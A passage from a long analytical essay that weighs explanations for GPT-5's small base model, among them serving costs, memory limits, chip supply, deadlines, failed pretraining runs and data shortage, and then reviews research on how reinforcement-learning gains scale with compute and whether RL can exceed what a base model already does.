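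These limits are not strict. DeepSeek served its V3 model from groups of 320 chips in 40 servers by sending each token to the servers that held the parts of the network it needed. Nesov doubts that this would work well for the largest models, because the delays between servers add up over many layers. Outsiders can't check this engineering judgement against what OpenAI does. Nesov also points out that his argument doesn't explain why OpenAI did not bring GPT-4.5 back with reasoning training once it had more racks.

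The memory limit restricts a model's size but not how long a lab can train it. Suppose a lab starts from the best model for GPT-4's compute and then uses ten times as much compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law from the previous section, training a model of the same size on more text cuts the reducible loss by 28%, compared with 34% if the lab can also enlarge the model. A lab short of memory but confident in pretraining would therefore train a small model for much longer. Nesov thinks OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, using about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times Epoch AI's estimate. If he is right, it is a mistake to judge a lab's confidence in pretraining by the size of its models.

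### Slow models make slow RL

A slow model is a bigger problem in RL than in ordinary use. Each training step needs new attempts from the current model, which writes each attempt one token at a time. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but don't make an attempt finish sooner.

Suppose an attempt runs to 50,000 tokens. It takes 35 minutes at 24 tokens a second and less than seven at 125. If every training step has to wait for an attempt of this length, 90 days allow about 3,700 steps at the slower speed and 19,000 at the faster one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Nesov argues that for this reason a model too large for its hardware cannot get good RL in the few months a lab usually has. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but attempts become less useful the older that version is.

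A much larger base would have meant fewer steps of RL on the hardware of early 2025. OpenAI could have valued pretraining highly and still decided that a small base with a lot of RL would perform better than a large base with little RL.

### The supply of chips

According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of hundredfold increases. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. At 30% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 200,000 H100s would do about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. Reaching 10²⁷ in that time would take about 430,000 H100s, or 200,000 running somewhat more efficiently in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but doubles the peak speed.

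The article concludes that OpenAI would have had to tie up around half its fleet for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". It cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which leaves 280,000 chips. Even the minimum of 200,000 would have left only 80,000 for all the company's experiments and RL. The article's higher figure of 800,000 chips was calculated separately by multiplying the 25,000 A100s used for GPT-4 by 100 and counting one H100 as three A100s.

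Chip supply is a convincing reason for not making a hundredfold jump, but Greenblatt's claim is about a substantially better base, which would have needed far fewer chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in 2024, and by January 2025 even 100,000 was only a fifth of its fleet. It could have done another run of that size with newer data and methods.

Both RL and pretraining need chips, so a general shortage isn't in itself a reason to favour RL. If anything, a lab with few chips has to decide more carefully how to use them, which makes its choice between the two more informative. A shortage does hinder pretraining more in one respect, because a large run needs many chips at once for months, whereas a lab can generate RL attempts on smaller groups of chips in different places.

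### Too little time before the next release

Epoch AI's explanation is mainly about how much time OpenAI had. The techniques for large-scale reasoning training emerged around September 2024, about when OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was nearly complete by early July 2025, roughly ten months later. A new pretraining run as long as GPT-4.5's would have taken three to five and a half of those months. OpenAI would have had to prepare the run, apply RL to the resulting model and test it in the remaining time.

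OpenAI already had GPT-4.5's base, so it could have skipped the new run and applied RL to that base. Epoch's explanation is that RL needs many experiments, which take more time and compute on a larger model. If GPT-4.5 was five times as large as GPT-4o, as the AI Futures Project inferred from its price, each experiment needed about five times as much compute, so OpenAI could have run only about a fifth as many with the same compute.

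Epoch also says that OpenAI didn't have enough high-quality data for post-training. This shortage is a weaker reason to choose a small base, because the same data can train a large model. It better explains why OpenAI didn't keep adding RL to the small model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's.

Competition put pressure on OpenAI not to wait. Anthropic's models had consistently been better than OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In You's view, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and regarded that as "a big disaster". According to Transformer, waiting for a scaled-up model would have taken another year.

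All this is plausible, but Epoch infers it from the timing and the state of the market, not from accounts by people who made the decision. Time pressure also can't explain why OpenAI had no better base ready by the end of 2024. It had been trying to build GPT-5 since 2023, and the result was GPT-4.5.

### When a large run fails

OpenAI's staff have said that training GPT-4.5 came close to the limits of their systems. In remarks collected in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, Tootoonchian said the run was "at the edge of what we could keep up with" and that the next tenfold increase would need fault-tolerant systems. The team had to track down a bug that caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. At one stage, the status tracker showed an estimated run time of about two years. Performance improved sharply after the team fixed a few of the problems.

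Labs other than OpenAI have had this trouble too. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that labs sometimes use their extra chips to train larger models that "needed more than one try to get right".

OpenAI may have used a small base for GPT-5 because it tried to build a better one after GPT-4.5 and failed, not because it preferred a small one. The reports of failed optimisations and SemiAnalysis's statement about unfinished runs both suggest this. In late 2025, The Information again reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, and attributed the quality of Google's Gemini 3 to improvements in pretraining. Google's success suggests that the problem was specific to OpenAI, and that a lab able to do pretraining well could still benefit from it.

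A commenter on the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* saw "massive" diminishing returns in the same situation, arguing that OpenAI had spent billions over two years and couldn't build anything much bigger and more capable than GPT-4. The commenter treats failure and low returns as the same thing. A run ruined by a software fault brings no return on the money spent, but it might have been well worth its cost if it had worked. OpenAI would have good reason to favour RL while its large runs were failing, but only until it fixed them.

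### Running short of text

The GPT-4.5 team also said that data had become a limit. Up to GPT-4, OpenAI had mostly been short of compute, but with GPT-4.5 it was "much more data bound" in some respects, according to the remarks in *GPT-4.5*. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes the team saying that compute no longer limited the best models it could produce. Speaking more generally at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Sutskever said that there is only one internet, as CoRecursive's *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* recounts. A year earlier, he had described the data situation as "still quite good".

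Nesov places the start of the shortage later, with the training runs of 2027. He assumes that a lab can collect up to 200 trillion unique tokens. The best model for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the largest run he expects for a 2025 model, would need 110 trillion. But he guesses that only half of the 200 trillion tokens are text. If only text counts, a 2025 model would already be slightly short of data, which fits better with what the GPT-4.5 team said.

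Labs may find more data. In *Scaling Laws*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) note that people upload 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day, and estimate that Meta has about a hundred times as much data as the public internet. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, says in the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that people have often declared an end to scaling, and that better engineering or research has always got past the bottleneck. He would be expected to say this, since his company is spending billions on pretraining, and past success doesn't guarantee that labs will find more text.

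A shortage of text is a reason for weak returns, whereas a failed run is an alternative explanation for the smaller base. If OpenAI avoided a larger run because it lacked the data to make one worthwhile, Greenblatt read its view correctly.

### Large models used as teachers

A lab can also train a large model, keep it private and use it to improve a smaller one. Anthropic may have done this with Claude 3.5 Opus. Patel and colleagues reported that Opus generated training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and graded Sonnet's answers. Customers got a much better Sonnet that cost about the same to run. A better large model helps more because it generates better examples and makes fewer grading mistakes.

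Amodei denied part of this the following month, writing that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial that Anthropic had used Opus 3.5. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the SemiAnalysis report was about the second. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024. That fits the June version and leaves open how Anthropic trained the October one.

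According to Understanding AI, SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, in the same way. There is no direct evidence that GPT-5 learned from GPT-4.5, but if it did, OpenAI relied on pretraining much more than GPT-5's small base would suggest.

### How much of the inference survives

Whether these explanations compete with Greenblatt's depends on what "return on pretraining" means. It can mean how much more capable a model becomes for each extra unit of compute or, more broadly, how much the company gains after accounting for serving costs, delays and the risk of failure.

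| Explanation | What it predicts | Competes with weak returns in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | Larger models exist but are expensive or rationed; defaults grow as chips get cheaper | Yes |
| Memory limits | Model size jumps when larger linked groups of chips arrive | Yes |
| Chip supply | The largest runs grow in step with the fleet | Only for very large jumps |
| Time and competition | A larger base follows once a lab has RL working well | Yes |
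| Failed runs | Other labs gain from pretraining; OpenAI rebuilds its own | Yes |
| Limits on text | All labs see smaller gains at about the same scale | No, it is a cause of them |
| Distillation | Small models improve while labs keep training large ones privately | Yes |

In the broad sense, most of the table restates Greenblatt's conclusion. A model that is expensive to serve and arrives a year late is worth less to OpenAI, however capable it is. If OpenAI was free to choose, its choice shows that it expected more overall from RL on a small base. But that is close to saying OpenAI chose what it thought best. Failed runs are an exception even in this sense, because a company that tried and failed to build a better base did not choose to go without one.

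The argument in Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research depends on something closer to the narrow sense. The post raises the possibility that progress will slow because labs are applying more and more RL to a base that isn't improving. If the base isn't improving because returns in the narrow sense are weak, that slowdown would be likely to last. If the cause was scarce racks or a faulty run, better bases should appear once OpenAI solves the problem.

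Other possible reasons for keeping a smaller base make that choice weaker evidence that OpenAI thought pretraining had weak narrow returns compared with RL. To use invented numbers, suppose an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that OpenAI held this view, and that if it did, there was a 90% chance that GPT-5 would have no substantially better base. If the chance under the opposite view was only 20%, learning that GPT-5 had no such base should raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 82%. But serving costs, memory, deadlines and failed runs could easily have led to the same outcome under the opposite view. If they raise that 20% to 60%, the estimate should rise only to 60%.

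The true numbers are unknown, but a modest update like the second seems about right and is consistent with Greenblatt's phrase "some evidence". GPT-5's base is better evidence about RL than about pretraining. OpenAI could get unusually cheap gains from RL in 2025, as the two-term model would predict for a method on which labs had spent so little. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made a similar point in a post quoted by Transformer, saying that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". GPT-5's base gives much weaker support to the idea that another large pretraining run would have added little to the model's abilities, and the reports that OpenAI tried to improve its pretraining are evidence that the company didn't believe this.

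## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

In the two-term model, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, b, to the score. Researchers can test this assumption by training one base model with increasing amounts of RL and plotting its scores. If b stays high as compute grows, OpenAI had good reason to keep moving money into RL after GPT-5, but RL's advantage in 2025 was bound to be brief if b falls quickly.

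### An S-shaped curve

The largest public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The work, done mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours, on slower chips, to train R1.

Most of the runs started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, which the team had already fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. The team took 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, set aside 1,000 at random and trained on the others, going through them several times. A typical training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 held-out problems, and its pass rate became one point on the curve. The team then fitted this formula:

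R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. The other four quantities describe the run:

- **R₀** is the pass rate at the start.
- **A** is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches as compute grows without limit.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. A smaller value means faster progress.
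- **B** sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is ninefold if B is 2.

On a curve like this, b changes with every step. If B is 2, the tenfold increase in compute centred on C_mid brings 82% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase brings 9%. Under the Chinchilla law, gains from pretraining shrink much more slowly, by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute.

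### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time and looked at whether A moved or only the speed.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| An update rule that caps the influence of tokens whose probability has shifted a lot, instead of ignoring them | much higher | faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | up from 0.52 to 0.61 | no gain |
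| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| Larger batches | higher | slower at first |
| Generating new attempts while training on earlier ones | about the same | much faster |
| Different ways of normalising the rewards | about the same | about the same |

The arithmetic matters because the chips that generate the model's attempts and the chips that train on them run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL compares those probabilities, and small mismatches can spoil the updates. A larger base model also raised the performance ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

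The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its ceiling of 0.61 was higher than the ceilings of recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax, some of which had looked better at small budgets. The team then undid the choices one at a time, and most of the earlier differences in the ceiling disappeared. The model reached nearly the same level even with the old update rule or the less precise arithmetic. Going back to the old update rule mainly slowed learning. B fell from 2.01 to 1.77, so compute had to grow twelvefold, instead of ninefold, to go from 10% to 90% of the gain.

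So a low performance ceiling may come from a flaw in the method rather than a limit of RL, and a single fix can help a fragile recipe much more than a robust one. A lab that finds such a fix gets better results from RL without using more compute, though an outsider could easily attribute the improvement to extra compute.

### How well early results predict later ones

For the 16,000-hour runs, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 8,000 hours and predicted the rest. For their largest run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 hours and predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. The later results fell close to the curve both times. The S-curve fitted to the largest run had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% for the same run.

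The team also ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings. The fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-curve on a Qwen base with 14 billion parameters. They fitted the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps and separated only in the extension. There, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out, as the S-curve predicts.

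That seriously limits attempts to find a ceiling early. Most runs end well before the curve visibly bends, and until then the data are about as consistent with no nearby ceiling as with one just ahead. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas are good approximations over a short stretch of training, so a close fit there is little evidence about what happens much further on. Their forecasts worked well for mathematics and less well for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to performance on problems like the ones in training.

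ScaleRL may not suit every model. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) tested it on a very weak Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. ScaleRL beat ordinary GRPO on two of five tests and lost on three, and most scores were below 10% with either method.

### Toby Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's published charts cover a much wider range of compute than these experiments. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated from the charts how RL compares with other uses of compute.

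Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates two effects of RL in reasoning models. RL can make a model better at a given answer length, and it can teach the model to use much longer answers. The paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have been its starting point. On a chart of score against answer length, with length on a logarithmic scale, the newer model's results form a straight line, and the older model is only slightly below it. That small gap is the gain from RL at a fixed length. The newer model gains much more from answers about 30 times as long.

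Epoch AI used the same models and estimated that the two effects were about equal. The estimates probably differ partly because Ord's method also counts as longer reasoning the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares two charts from the launch of o1, both showing accuracy on AIME. In one, 100 times as much RL compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%. In the other, 100 times as much reasoning raises it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much reasoning or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

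OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold range. A revised version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a labelled copy of the charts that confirms the range.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used an estimate that 100 times as much pretraining compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much reasoning. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning does for the same gain, so the 1,000-fold increase becomes a 1,000,000-fold one. On this estimate, matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

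### Checking the multiples

The slopes are reasonably consistent with Ord's figure of 10,000 times as much compute for a 60-point gain, though his figure is rounded up generously. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much. On the chart from the o3 launch, the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times as much compute for 60 points.

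The conversion to pretraining has much weaker support. One of Ord's two sources, Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in compute at the time of play. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would replace about a 225-fold increase at the time of play, well short of 1,000. The other source, Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), gives a looser rule. As quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, reducing either training or inference compute by a factor of ten requires increasing the other by "somewhat more" than a factor of ten.

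A more recent comparison gives nearly the same answer as Jones. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.6 million tokens to match a score on GPQA Diamond that the larger model reaches with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens. (The article gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 14-fold is 1.16.)

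| To gain as much as from 100 times the pretraining | Ord | Using Jones | Using MIRI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in reasoning | 1,000× | 225× | about 210× |
| Increase in RL compute | 1,000,000× | about 51,000× | about 43,000× |
| Increase in total training compute, if RL and pretraining start equal | about 500,000× | about 25,000× | about 21,000× |

Ord's figure of 1,000 has a basis in an earlier Ord essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which says that ten times as much reasoning is often worth about 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. So 100 times the pretraining is worth 100 to 10,000 times the reasoning, with 1,000 in the middle. Ord's conversion from reasoning to RL squares these figures, which widens the range to between 10,000 and 100 million times the RL.

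Even with the multiple cut from a million to about 50,000, RL is still an impractical substitute for pretraining. For a lab that already uses equal compute for both, scaling pretraining 100-fold would raise total training compute about 50-fold, while scaling RL 50,000-fold would raise it more than 20,000-fold.

These multiples also give values for b in the two-term model. If six tenfold steps of RL are worth two of pretraining, b is a third of a. With the lower multiples, it is a little over two-fifths. If pretraining spending starts at 100 times RL spending, the next dollar would still improve performance 33 to 43 times as much in RL as in pretraining. That advantage would disappear once RL spending reached roughly a third to two-fifths of pretraining spending. Ord's pessimism about RL is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's guess about what OpenAI believed in early 2025, though it implies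 that the belief would soon stop being true.

Ord reached a similar conclusion. In October, he expected RL compute to have room for one more cheap tenfold increase. His revised version allows for an increase of 10 or 100 times. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

Ord also compares GPT-5 with o3, which needs about three times as many tokens to match it on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord would expect this difference if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3. But a better base model or training for shorter answers could also have produced it.

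### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The slopes come from a few points on charts of OpenAI's earliest reasoning models, when RL was so cheap that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's in Khatri and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's line were twice as steep, the same gain would take two tenfold increases in compute instead of four, which is 100-fold rather than 10,000-fold.

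ScaleRL's experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the improvement may not carry over. Still, the slopes in the two sets of results are very different. If the o1 and o3 chart is part of an S-curve running from 0% to 100%, B is about 0.33, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 600,000 times as much compute. With B near 2, as in ScaleRL, it takes nine times as much. The slope is not a fixed property of RL, and one likely reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues trained on the same problems repeatedly, while OpenAI could keep adding harder ones. OpenAI's chart also joins two models, so its slope includes any improvements in method between them.

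Epoch also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

On the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *How well does RL scale?*, one commenter objected that longer reasoning can't replace RL beyond some point. The commenter argued that an older model given 100 times as long to think still levels off below GPT-5, and that RL is valuable because it raises this limit, even if longer reasoning is the cheaper way to gain a few points below it. Ord accepted that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that customers still pay for the reasoning every time they use the model.

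Another commenter pointed out that labs may use a lot of compute on RL to teach skills that pretraining can't. For abilities that both methods can improve, the best share of compute for RL might be only 5%, but a lab might still give RL 70% of its compute to teach those other skills. If so, a large RL budget is weaker evidence of low returns from pretraining.

### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

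Ord suggests that RL scales poorly because it gives the model so little to learn from. When a program marks an attempt right or wrong, the result carries at most one bit of information. It carries much less if the outcome was predictable. For a success rate p, the average information, or entropy, is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Predictable outcomes also waste attempts, because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results. Chen and colleagues calculate that, of N attempts, an average of N × (1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) end up in such a group. The last column of the table applies this formula to groups of 16.

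| Success rate | Information per attempt | Attempts out of 16 that affect training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 16 |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 2.4 |

In pretraining, the model gets a signal at every token. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a model trained with GPT-4's compute has a loss of 1.90, or 2.7 bits per token. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit. Since pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token and RL takes eight, pretraining gets about 36,000 times as much information per FLOP. This is consistent with Ord's figure that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much.

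The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because nearly all of those 2.7 bits are noise that no model could predict. Only 0.12 bits per token are reducible, and counting just those lowers the ratio to about 1,600.

Bits also differ in how much they improve a model. One reader of *How well does RL scale?* estimated that perhaps a millionth of the information in o3's weights came from RL, yet o3 is plainly much more than a millionth better than GPT-4o. A bit from RL concerns whether a whole approach to a problem worked, while a bit from pretraining may help predict a surname or a turn of phrase. In one coding problem that Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined, the base model used three methods over 16 attempts, and after RL it used just one of them in all 16, a choice that takes at most 1.6 bits to specify.

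Even if all bits are equally useful, the argument has a gap, because a constant inefficiency would not flatten the slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for everything it learns, its curve on a logarithmic scale would shift right but stay just as steep, so each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. A commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob made this point, and Ord agreed. The slope would be flatter only if the information per FLOP fell as training went on.

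The slope does fall if attempts get longer. Ord notes that the attempts in DeepSeek's R1 training grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases in compute for each one in pretraining, compared with Ord's three. That would put b between a half and two-thirds of a.

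### Dividing a fixed RL budget

A model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, so a lab can get more from the same budget by choosing such problems. It can also vary the number of attempts per problem. GRPO normally uses the same number for every problem on every pass through the data. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps the total fixed but shifts attempts towards the problems and passes where the model should learn most from them.

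*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied the more basic choices of how many problems to use per step, how many attempts to make at each problem and how many steps to run. The experiments took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

With a small budget, the best results came from a few attempts per problem and many steps. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. For easier problems, which the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512 attempts, and going up to 2,048 didn't help. For problems the base model solved at most 6% of the time, it levelled off sooner because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved. The number of problems per step mattered much less on the easier set.

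The paper explains the value of extra attempts by interference between problems. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. After training, the pass rate was close to zero on some problems that the base model could often solve. Progress was more even across problems when the model made more attempts at each.

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem made almost no difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed. They thought a difference might appear with much larger batches. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper, even recommends the opposite allocation. If every attempt uses the same share of the budget, its error bound strongly favours more prompts over more attempts at each. However, that bound covers how well results carry over to new prompts,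 while Cheng, Xie and colleagues reused a fixed set of problems. When they cut that set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts fell to 256, and the model began to overfit with more. A lab with plenty of fresh problems might therefore do better to use more of them.

A lab also has to choose the size of the model and how to score its attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal total compute, so the larger models got fewer attempts and updates. For the 3-billion model, the best runs used about 72% of their compute on updates when a simple rule scored the answers. They used about 44% on updates when a second model, with 7 billion parameters, scored the reasoning, partly because the scoring itself took some of the compute.

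Those percentages describe the runs with the highest training reward. On two standard mathematics tests, the best run for each type of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4%. With 500 test questions, chance gives each score a standard error of about two points, so the tests can't establish which type of reward is better. The paper does not propose a general rule.

### From small experiments to frontier models

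The largest of these runs used 100,000 GB200-hours. If half of Grok 4's training cost went to RL, xAI used the equivalent of perhaps 50 million GB200-hours on it, or 500 times as many. Researchers have tested the S-curve's forecasts only up to about two to three times the compute in the data they fitted, which is little evidence that the forecasts would hold over a 500-fold increase.

Most of the training problems were also short mathematics questions with a single answer that a program can check almost instantly. The exceptions mostly added code. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, its scores on both followed their predicted curves. Labs now also use RL to train agents on tasks with many steps, where attempts are longer and success is harder to judge. Khatri and colleagues leave that kind of training to future work.

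None of the experiments varied the amount of pretraining, so they measure b but not a. Greenblatt's inference depends on the ratio between the two. Ord's multiples imply a value for that ratio, but only by combining a slope from one mathematics competition with an exchange rate that other researchers estimated on different tasks.

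## Whether reinforcement learning can exceed what the base can do

The S-curves in the previous section level off at a ceiling, which a better recipe or a larger base can raise. Some researchers suspect a harder limit: that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base already produced occasionally. If so, a lab that kept its base would eventually run out of gains however much RL it did. According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a lab should put its effort into pretraining and data if RL mainly makes models more reliable, because the base then sets the ceiling, and into better RL if RL adds new abilities.

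### One attempt and many

The dispute turns on two measures. A model's pass@1 on a problem is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and its pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its pass@100 is about 63%. With 1,000 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the problem at least once.

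RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves 80 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 20. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 80%. The base model scores higher once each model gets 32 or more attempts per problem.

Researchers use pass@k at a large k as a rough test of whether a model can, in practice, solve a problem at all. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so in principle any base could produce any solution by chance.

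### Bases that overtake their RL-trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared four months before GPT-5, compared open models with RL-trained versions of the same models. For mathematics, it used Qwen2.5 bases with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base with 8 billion, on six tests ranging from school word problems to the AIME. It also tested models on coding and on questions about images. It used values of k up to 1,024.

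The RL-trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one of the team's own training runs, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling.

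Yue and colleagues concluded that the base limits what RL can achieve. On the 2024 AIME, the base could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. The base also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though the team checked this on only two problems. Changing the RL algorithm made little difference, but distillation helped. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base at every k.

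The pattern still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* reports an RL run on Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 questions, such as a year's AIME, that drop would equal one problem.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with hundreds of attempts can also reach the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it, and used a smaller model to judge each piece of reasoning several times.

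When only the final answer counted, the base model eventually caught up with the RL-trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

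Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time. Then 42% of attempts earn the reward. GRPO gives attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of about +0.97, and those with flawed reasoning about −0.24. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, because it leads to the right answer more often.

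None of this refutes the claim that RL only amplifies abilities the base already has. The calculation needs some correct reasoning to start from, and if the base never reasons correctly about a problem, training has none to reinforce. Lucky guesses can't explain the coding results, where Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover even though a program has to pass every test. They also read the base's successful answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound derivation for five of the six problems they could judge. Wen and colleagues show that pass@k overstates base models' ability in mathematics, but their evidence comes from one pair of models and an 8-billion-parameter judge model that they admit makes mistakes.

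### Solutions gained and lost

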